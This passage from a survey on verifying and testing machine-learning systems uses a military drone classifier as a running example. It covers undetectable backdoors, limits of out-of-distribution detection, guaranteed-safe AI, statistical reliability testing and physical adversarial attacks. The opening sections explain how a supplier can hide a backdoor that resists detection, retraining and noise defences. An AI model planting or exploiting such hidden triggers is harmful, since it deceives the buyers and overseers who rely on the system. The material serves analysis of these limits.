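*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a supplier who, unlike the developers discussed so far, is dishonest and sells a classifier with a backdoor. Anyone who holds a secret key can slightly change any input to get the output they want. For example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and the supplier then sells applicants a service that alters the last digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan. With a drone classifier, the obvious aim would be to make trucks register as ambulances. However, the theorems cover small changes to an image's pixel values, and an enemy would still have to produce those changes with paint or nets.

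A supplier can backdoor any classifier in a way that a buyer cannot feasibly detect by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. Without the key, the buyer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the honest version, so test scores don't help, however large the test. This result assumes that digital signatures, such as those that protect software updates, cannot feasibly be forged. It does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from a buyer who inspects the weights.

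Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can tamper undetectably with two simple kinds of model, even when the buyer has the weights and the training data. The two kinds are models trained with random Fourier features and ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random neurons. The supplier runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof rests on a cryptographic assumption, because any efficient detector would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. It does not cover deep networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues left other training methods as an open question.

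Their result also limits robustness proofs. Suppose that honest training produced robust networks of one of these kinds, and that a fast, sound verifier could prove their robustness. The verifier would have to fail on the backdoored versions, because every input to them has a slightly altered neighbour that gets the wrong label. Running the verifier would then reveal whether a network had a backdoor, which the theorem rules out. So no fast verifier can reliably prove robustness even for the honest networks, although a verifier with unlimited time still could.

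A buyer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues examine several ways:

- The buyer can supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the supplier ran the training correctly. This costs the supplier considerably more than the training itself, and it only suits suppliers who provide computing power. If the buyer also needs the supplier's expertise, there is no agreed procedure to check.
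- The buyer can train the network a little further. The signature-based backdoors can survive this, and for the others the question is open.
- The buyer can add noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing. This works if the buyer knows how large a change the key holder makes. A supplier who knows the noise level can prepare a larger one, and enough noise to defeat that may make the classifier useless.

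*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two others, 2024) gives methods that provably remove backdoors without detecting them. In one, the buyer queries the model at many randomised inputs related to the original input and combines the answers, so a trigger in the original has no effect. The proof requires the true answers to closely follow a simple mathematical form, such as a linear function, and nobody has such a formula for tasks like deciding whether a picture shows an ambulance.

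### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

A classifier with three labels will assign one of them even to a picture of something that fits none of them, such as a combine harvester. Its developers would prefer it to flag the picture as unfamiliar so that a person can review it. This task, called out-of-distribution detection, is difficult because the training data contain no examples of what the detector has to catch.

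In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether any algorithm can learn to detect inputs from outside the training distribution. They call this task learnable if some algorithm's average error approaches the best achievable as the training set grows, at a known rate, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. No algorithm meets this standard if the combinations are unrestricted.

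Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect when they look the same as familiar ones. Suppose tarpaulins cover 10 per cent of familiar vehicles and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and all covered vehicles look alike. If 1 per cent of 10,000 vehicles are unfamiliar, 990 familiar and 50 unfamiliar vehicles are covered, so the detector makes fewer mistakes by accepting covered vehicles. If half are unfamiliar, 500 familiar and 2,500 unfamiliar vehicles are covered, so it should flag them. The training pictures are identical in both situations, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use.

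Detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look alike. Any finite set of training pictures leaves gaps, and a gap might contain more familiar vehicles or unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues proved that, when the two kinds of input never overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures satisfy this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour pictures of just 32 by 32 pixels. A guarantee that errors eventually disappear is of little use if the detector may first have to see a large share of them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result for inputs that vary continuously, showing that detection can fail even if the detector may be any function and no limit is set in advance on how many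 examples it needs.

Garov and Chaudhuri also found assumptions that make detection learnable. One is that every familiar input is at least a distance τ from every unfamiliar one. A detector that accepts a picture only if it lies within τ of some training picture then never accepts an unfamiliar vehicle, and its false-alarm rate falls toward zero as the training set grows. But when pictures have thousands of pixels, covering all the familiar ones this way could take more examples than anyone can collect. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of input never overlap and the probability of one kind varies smoothly from picture to picture.

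Fang and colleagues give an exact criterion for when unfamiliar inputs can be detected, given a limited number of possible training distributions. There must be a single detector that is nearly as good as possible both at accepting familiar inputs and at rejecting every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

These results fit what developers see in practice. Detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may be because benchmark data have convenient properties, such as clear separation. An opponent who paints a truck to look like an ambulance deliberately removes that separation. If the two vehicles look identical in pictures, no algorithm can distinguish them using the pictures alone, although a heat sensor might.

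### The specification gap

Even with unlimited time and perfect data, a verifier would still need somebody to write down the property P. For a weapon, P would have to contain words such as "civilian", "surrendering" and "proportionate", which have no agreed definition in terms of sensor readings.

The laws of war rely on membership, intention and anticipated military advantage, which an image does not show. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, a civilian is roughly anyone outside the armed forces, and loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers may not attack a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. They also may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. Even people who agree on all the facts can disagree about when harm becomes excessive.

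A developer can replace "surrendering" with a checkable condition, such as "both arms raised and no weapon within two metres". A verifier might then prove that the system never targets a person who meets that condition. But the condition leaves out a wounded soldier who cannot lift an arm, and the proof would not reveal the omission. Somebody has to judge whether the condition is close enough to what the law means by "surrendering".

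This is an argument rather than a theorem, since nobody has proved that an adequate definition is impossible. For some purposes, engineers can do without one. For example, a rule that a weapon must never strike within 500 metres of a listed hospital is easy to state formally, though its value depends on who compiled the list and how recently.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, acknowledge the same difficulty with the word "harm", which has edge cases that people dispute. They propose making every assumption explicit. Their systems would have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In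 the VerticalCAS benchmark, a small example, the equations of motion and the assumed pilot responses are the world model, the 100-foot separation is the specification, and CORA is the verifier.

The world model allows a specification to cover outcomes ("nobody in the building is hurt") as well as outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks interpret some of its human concepts. For example, a formula could contain the term "surrendering" and rely on a network to recognize it. The proof would be only as reliable as that network, which developers would have to test like any other classifier.

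Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing a model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair defence of modelling, but ε cannot be proved and has to come from observation or judgement.

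Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal only moves the problem, because its advocates still have to convince him that the world model matches the real world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades, and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely soon. One of the proposal's co-authors replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where a commenter asked how anyone could construct a model that safely covers all of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested that the model allow for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. This avoids claiming more certainty than the evidence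 supports, but if the set is wide enough to include everything an adversary might do, the verifier may be unable to prove anything useful.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into this line of work through a programme that Dalrymple launched. The original aim was to run advanced AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a planned round of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency later dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's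 main application.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, reports in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million has moved from machine learning to verification tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA is now funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

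ARIA gave the pace of AI progress as its reason for the change, so the change is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. It does move the programme towards problems whose specifications are easier to write. For example, "this program never reads memory outside its own area" has an exact meaning, unlike "this strike is proportionate". Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA has also funded six teams, including lawyers, economists and philosophers, to study how specifications can reflect what a society values.

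### Computation, information and definition

NP-completeness and undetectable backdoors are limits of computation. The weights determine whether a property holds, and somebody with unlimited time could work it out. In practice, developers can choose networks that are easier to verify, and buyers can insist on controlling the training. Rice's theorem is also a limit of computation, but more time would not help, so the remedy is to restrict the program.

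Missing information limits out-of-distribution detection. Training images do not show what unfamiliar inputs will look like or how often they will occur, and a faster computer cannot supply that information. Another sensor, or a well-supported assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from the training images, can supply some of it.

The specification gap is a limit in defining what a system should do. More data could improve the estimate of how many civilians a strike would harm, and more computing could produce it faster, but people would still have to decide how many is excessive.

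## Statistical testing: how many trials support how strong a claim

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, engineers can still run it many times and count the failures. This doesn't require a formal definition of "ambulance", because a person can judge each output. But the smaller the failure rate engineers want to claim, the more trials they need, and for the most critical systems they would need more than they can run.

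### The rule of three

Suppose the drone classifier mislabels a fraction p of ambulances, and a tester shows it n ambulances chosen independently and at random. The chance that it labels all of them correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would have given a perfect score less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

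p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier labels n ambulances without a mistake, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate on ambulances is at most about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 300 ambulances, the bound is about 1 in 100. A single mistake in the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The 95 per cent means that a classifier with a failure rate above the bound would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the classifier's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

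The trials must be independent. Video frames of the same ambulance are not, because a classifier that recognises it in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. If 3,000 frames show only 30 ambulances, and the classifier recognises each ambulance in all of its frames or in none, n is 30 and the bound is about 10 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. The tester must also draw the ambulances from the conditions that the claim covers.

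### Rates too small to test

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the usual requirement for airliners as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, although the official figure excludes software faults. This is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years if 1,000 copies are tested at once.

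In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Other claims require more driving, and more common events require less:

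| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the second row are so high because an estimate that precise requires about 96 failures, however long they take to happen. Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure, and the records of driverless fleets mostly cover these events.

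Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined whether developers could avoid so much testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, the last of those faults would take an expected 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

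Developers might also have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so versions tend to fail together even if the teams never meet. Two drone classifiers are likely to fail together too, because a vehicle that covers twelve pixels is hard for both. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as much testing as measuring how often the voting system fails.

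Butler and Finelli allow one theoretical exception. If a system receives one input a day in service, and testers can run a new input every tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 1.3 years. The drone classifier also runs quickly, but its testers would need billions of independent pictures with known correct answers.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a failure-free test should give that a system will keep working. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million failure-free hours essentially has to believe before the test that the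 system can run that long.

Such a belief needs other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found each kind limited. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, the same reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next. A proof is only as good as its formal model of the product and its surroundings. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically. Some products are this reliable, and the record of many copies in use can eventually show it, but it is difficult to know beforehand. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

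### Starting from prior evidence

Developers normally have some reason to think a car is safe before they test it on public roads. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) take this into account using conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability distribution over every possible failure rate, which an assessor can rarely justify. In the conservative version, the assessor supplies one or two defensible statements about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the distribution that fits them and gives the least confidence in the car.

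In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Among 100 designs that look equally good before road testing, the worst case is that 90 are exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and ten are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers. After 69 million miles each, on average 89.3 of the safe designs and 4.7 of the dangerous ones will have had no fatal accident. About 95 per cent of the designs with a clean record are therefore safe, so 69 million miles are enough to support the claim for which Kalra and Paddock require 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 per cent sure at the start needs 476 million miles for the same claim.

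The saving comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90 per cent, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving the car a simple safety system that can stop it without machine learning, so that engineers can verify that system by conventional methods. The record of similar systems would then show how far to trust the verification. The calculation also treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk. Salako and Zhao later extended the approach to tests whose results may be correlated.

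A new version of the software brings back some doubt about safety. Developers who are 99 per cent sure that it is no less safe than the old one need another 19 million clean miles, while those who are 80 per cent sure need 170 million, more than the old version needed. The requirement can be higher because the assessor had strong evidence for the old version's safety and has only a comparison for the new one. The same calculation applies when the same car moves to a new city.

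Caution can also backfire. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that intervenes when a car's plan looks unsafe. The monitor can make two types of error: missing a danger or raising a false alarm. If it makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who records the failure but not its type needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the same confidence. An assessor who takes the type into account needs about 10 trillion more in the worst case. If the assessor's starting beliefs also allow that a good monitor might almost never make that type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough, because the error may show that this is not a good monitor.

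These calculations assume that investigators know which decisions were errors. When the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so investigators have to reconstruct it with a model that may be wrong.

### Looking for rare failures in simulation

Simulated miles are easy to generate, but most randomly simulated miles provide little information about rare failures. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 to within about 1 per cent takes ten million runs, according to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019). Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often, then corrects the estimate for their increased frequency.

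Suppose a drone encounters both heavy snow and a truck under a net on one flight in 10,000. Testers put this combination into half of their simulated flights, which makes it 5,000 times as common as in real flights, so they count each failure there as 1/5,000 of a failure. If they simulate 1,000 flights and the system fails on 100 of the 500 with the combination, their estimate is (100/5,000)/1,000, or 2 failures per 100,000 flights. Random simulation would take about 50,000 flights to produce one failure.

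The estimate is correct on average only if the simulation can produce every kind of failure that occurs in use. Even then, it can be far off if the testers have concentrated on the wrong danger. Suppose the system also fails on 1 in 1,000 ordinary flights, for a reason nobody has thought of. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 500 ordinary flights would fail this way, in which case the estimate would be about 50 times too low. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) presents a method intended to address this problem by learning to sample several kinds of failure.

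With adaptive multilevel splitting, testers estimate the probability of a rare failure, such as a collision, in stages. They run a batch of simulations, keep those that came closest to a collision, restart copies from them, and repeat. If a tenth of the runs pass at each of five stages, the probability of a collision is about 1 in 100,000. The method outperformed both random simulation and importance sampling in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024). It helps most when a failure develops gradually, and much less when a classifier suddenly mislabels a vehicle without a near miss first.

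Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without estimating how often they happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a search program that disturbs a simulation step by step, with rewards that favour failures caused by likely disturbances. Lee used it to find the most likely routes to a near mid-air collision under a prototype collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with. Developers can fix the failures that the search finds, but they cannot infer a failure rate from a search that finds none.

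All of these methods need a realistic simulator and a probability for each condition or disturbance. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), for example, defines the risk of an accident under standard traffic conditions. Developers can use traffic recordings to estimate how often such conditions occur. In war, an opponent who learns that nets defeat the classifier will use more nets, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones.

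### When most alerts are false

The drone classifier's precision was only 15 per cent when 1 vehicle in 100 was a military truck, and even a much more accurate detector has this problem if targets are rarer. Suppose a detector marks 99 per cent of real targets (its sensitivity, or recall) and leaves 99 per cent of other objects unmarked (its specificity), and that 1 object in 1,000 is a real target. Among 100,000 objects, the detector marks 99 of the 100 targets and 999 of the 99,900 others. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or about 9 per cent, are correct.

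For 90 per cent of alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 11 of the 99,900 non-targets. Testers would need to run it on about 27,000 independent non-targets without a false alert to show, by the rule of three, that its false-alarm rate is that low.

A second detector with the same error rates could check each alert. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 91 per cent of the alerts that both confirmed would be correct. If both mistook the same farm vehicles for trucks, the second check would add very little. Butler and Finelli raised the same problem with voting programs. Testers can find out whether the detectors' errors are independent only by running both on the same objects.

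### Conformal prediction

Sometimes a classifier can give a short list of labels instead of committing to one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, guarantees how often the list contains the right label. For an input X with true label Y, it produces a set C(X) such that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the developer is willing to accept. With α = 0.1, the set contains the true label at least 90 per cent of the time.

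The developer needs some labelled pictures that were not used in training, say 999. Each picture's score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave the true label, so a high score means the network did badly. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as the cut-off. For a new picture, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.8, a label needs a probability of at least 0.2 to be in the set. A network that gives "military truck" 0.55, "ambulance" 0.40 and "civilian car" 0.05 would return "military truck or ambulance", which may be a useful warning to an analyst.

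The guarantee holds because the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999. Its true label's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it falls in the first 900 with probability 0.9. The proof does not require the network to be accurate, but a poor network often reaches 90 per cent by listing every label.

The 90 per cent is an average over all pictures. If 5 per cent of vehicles are ambulances, the sets could contain the right label for 94 per cent of other vehicles and only 14 per cent of ambulances, and the average would still be 90 per cent. The developer can fix this by finding a separate cut-off for ambulances, given enough labelled pictures of them. The same approach works for any group that the developer can identify in advance. However, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved that, for inputs that vary continuously, no method can give such a guarantee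 for every individual picture without further assumptions, unless the sets are uselessly large.

The overall 90 per cent also doesn't guarantee 90 per cent among pictures marked as trucks, which may be the only ones an analyst looks at. After distribution shift, the proof no longer applies. If snow makes high scores more common, for example, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Developers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to older pictures that resemble the new ones, but only if they know how the frequency of each kind of picture has changed and the old data include every kind.

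### Judging a test set, and testing without answers

A failure count depends on which inputs the testers chose, so researchers have looked for a way to tell whether a test set is thorough enough. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one test picture.

Neuron coverage resembles the aviation rule that tests must run every statement of code, but a neuron usually doesn't correspond to a requirement. Coverage also counts neurons one at a time, while a network's behaviour depends on combinations of them. Tests could activate all 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network and still try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

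Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They generated test sets with higher coverage and found that these exposed fewer defects, contained less natural images, and produced a narrower range of outputs. High coverage is poor evidence that the tests would find a network's faults, though low coverage may still point to parts of the network that no test has used.

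Metamorphic testing deals with a different problem, the lack of a test oracle. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. Rotating a drone image by 90 degrees, for instance, should not change a vehicle's label from "ambulance" to "truck". If the label changes, the tester knows that at least one of the two labels is wrong, even without knowing what the vehicle is.

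In *DeepTest* (2018), Yuchi Tian and colleagues added effects such as rain, fog and blur to road pictures and checked whether driving networks still chose roughly the same steering angle. They found thousands of cases where the networks did not. These checks don't require anyone to label the pictures, so testers can run them on very large collections.

The classifier that labels every vehicle "civilian car" would pass every one of these checks, because its mistakes are consistent. The rule of three can therefore bound how often a classifier contradicts itself, but not how often it is wrong. Testers also have to predict correctly how each change to the input should affect the output. Light fog should not change a steering angle, but a careful system should behave differently in fog thick enough to hide the road.

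### Language models

Language models add some statistical problems, because their benchmarks often contain related questions and the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the questions are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. But suppose the benchmark has 200 passages with five questions each, and results on the same passage have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 questions then provide only as much information as 333 independent ones, and the margin grows to 4.3 points. Evan Miller of Anthropic, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), found that accounting for related questions more than triples the margin on some popular benchmarks.

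Running the questions again removes only part of the uncertainty. If a model's chance of success varies from question to question, the variance of its average score is

(B + W/K)/n

where n is the number of questions and K the number of runs of each. B is the variance between questions, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. With 100 questions, B = 0.09 and W = 0.12, one run gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points and ten runs give 3.2. No number of runs can bring it below 3.0, because the benchmark still has only 100 questions. If the claim is only about these 100 questions, B drops out, and repeated runs can make the estimate as precise as the tester likes. But most people want to know how the model will do on other questions.

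The average can also hide how reliable a model is on each task. One model might always succeed on 90 per cent of tasks and always fail on the rest, while another has a 90 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every task. Both score 90 per cent on average, so a tester who runs each task once cannot tell them apart. But if a user needs eight successes in a row on the same task, the first model achieves this on 90 per cent of tasks and the second on about 43 per cent.

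In a 2025 paper, Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova argue that the standard formula for error bars is unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and usually makes the bars too narrow. For example, if a model answers all 30 questions in a test correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. By the rule of three, the model could still fail on nearly 10 per cent of such questions.

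## Controlled tests: accuracy when conditions differ from the training data

A statistical bound covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. A controlled test measures the effect of changing one condition while the network and the scoring stay fixed. Suppose a tester photographs the same 500 vehicles from the same height in July and again in January. If the drone classifier labels 475 correctly in July and 350 in January, the change to winter has lowered its accuracy by 25 percentage points. Few researchers have matched pictures like these. Most use data from different places or years, where several conditions change together.

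### Hospitals, continents and years

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021) assembles ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways developers meet in practice. One task is to decide whether a microscope image of a lymph node contains tumour tissue. Networks trained on slides from three hospitals were right about 93 per cent of the time on other slides from those hospitals, but only 70 per cent on slides from a new hospital. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan the tissue.

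Another dataset, closer to military use, contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, including hospitals, educational institutions and military facilities. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy averaged 53 per cent but was 32 per cent in Africa, the worst region. When they added images from the later years to the training data, accuracy in the worst region rose to 49 per cent, so the passage of time explains about 16 points of the loss there. They also tried several training methods meant to resist such shifts, and none was reliably better than ordinary training.

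### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one image classifier. The copies had the same design and training pictures, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. They scored almost the same on the ordinary test, with an average accuracy of 76 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

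This happens because many different rules fit the training data equally well. If most ambulances in the training pictures stand near hospitals, one copy of the drone classifier might rely mainly on the roof markings and another on the car park. Their test scores are the same as long as the test pictures also show ambulances near hospitals, and the difference appears only when an ambulance is photographed in a field. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the data and the test score don't determine which rule the network learns. They found the same pattern in medical networks, for example when they tested them on eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

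A stress-test result therefore applies only to one set of weights. If developers retrain the drone classifier on the same pictures with a new random seed, its overall accuracy may stay the same while its accuracy in snow changes. They could train ten copies and keep the one that does best in snow, but this only helps with the conditions they thought to test.

### Larger models

Developers now often start from large models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more from the web. These models do well on many of the older stress tests, partly because the web contains many blurred and pixelated pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six new kinds of distortion for a benchmark called *LAION-C*. The distortions were hard for many models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. In earlier comparisons of this kind, people had done better than models.

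Accuracy across regions has improved less evenly. On the public leaderboard for the satellite dataset in WILDS, a 2022 entry built on a large model trained on web data reached about 70 per cent on average and 48 per cent in the worst region. Both figures are much higher than in the original experiment, but the gap is still just over 20 points. An army that relied only on the average would overestimate the model's accuracy if it were fighting in the worst region.

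### Recognising military vehicles

The longest public record of controlled tests on military vehicles concerns synthetic-aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. In the 1990s the US military collected the MSTAR set of these pictures, which shows ten types of vehicle. Researchers usually train on pictures taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on pictures taken at 15 degrees. *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (Chen et al., 2016) reports 99 per cent accuracy on this test, and still about 96 per cent on four vehicle types at 30 degrees.

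These scores are inflated because the ground around a vehicle gives a clue to its type. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each part of a picture contributed to the network's answer, and found that networks relied partly on the background. This does not lower their scores on the standard test, because the test pictures have similar backgrounds to the training pictures. Researchers have used this dataset for decades, and it has the same problem as the hospital car park example.

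An army may have no radar images of a new enemy vehicle and have to simulate them. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained networks only on simulated images and tested them on real ones. The differences between simulated and real images caused serious problems at first, but changes to the training raised accuracy above 95 per cent. They could confirm this improvement only because they had real images to test on, which the army would lack.

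For ordinary cameras, the best-known figures come from press reporting. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Katrina Manson, 2024) reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Project Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time. Maven's figure fell to about 30 per cent on a snowy day. A drop of that size is plausible, but a summary figure cannot separate the effect of snow from that of other conditions, such as the light.

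An opponent who deliberately alters objects can reduce a model's accuracy more than the weather does. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered a real stop sign so that it would look to a driver like ordinary vandalism. The classifier they targeted misread the sign in all of their laboratory pictures and in about 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car. Du and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, altered real cars and their surroundings and significantly reduced a detector's ability to find the cars from above. Lighting, weather and distance make such attacks harder. Testers can measure a detector's accuracy against the alterations they know about, but an opponent could reduce it further with a new one.

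### Drones in simulation

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives figures on contrast and camouflage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked several language models to write software that steers a simulated drone into a vehicle, then varied the vehicle's motion, colours and surroundings.

The software written by Claude Opus 5 hit a parked vehicle in bright, contrasting colours on 80 per cent of launches. The rate fell to 47 per cent when the vehicle moved at road speed, and to 30 per cent with roadside clutter and varying speed. When the vehicle's colours blended into the ground, the rate fell to 8 per cent, and no other model's software hit the vehicle at all. No model consistently solved the settings with camouflage, decoys or an evading driver.

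How much a condition matters also depends on the task. In another of Anthropic's simulations, the drone had to drop an object within five metres of a target. Opus 5's software succeeded on 44 per cent of flights when the target was a camouflaged car zigzagging among obstacles, but only 28 per cent when the target was plain and the wind was gusting.

The steering results are less precise than they would be with 60 independent launches per setting. Each setting's launches came from five trials of 12, and within a trial the model kept revising the same program. The rates also don't transfer to real drones. Anthropic notes that its graphics are much simpler than reality, which makes some things easier, but that low contrast and camouflage are easier to produce in a simulation. Many real drones also have better cameras, including infrared ones.

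Someone designated the vehicle before each of these steering launches. A hit therefore shows that the software followed the vehicle, and would count as a success even if the vehicle were an ambulance.

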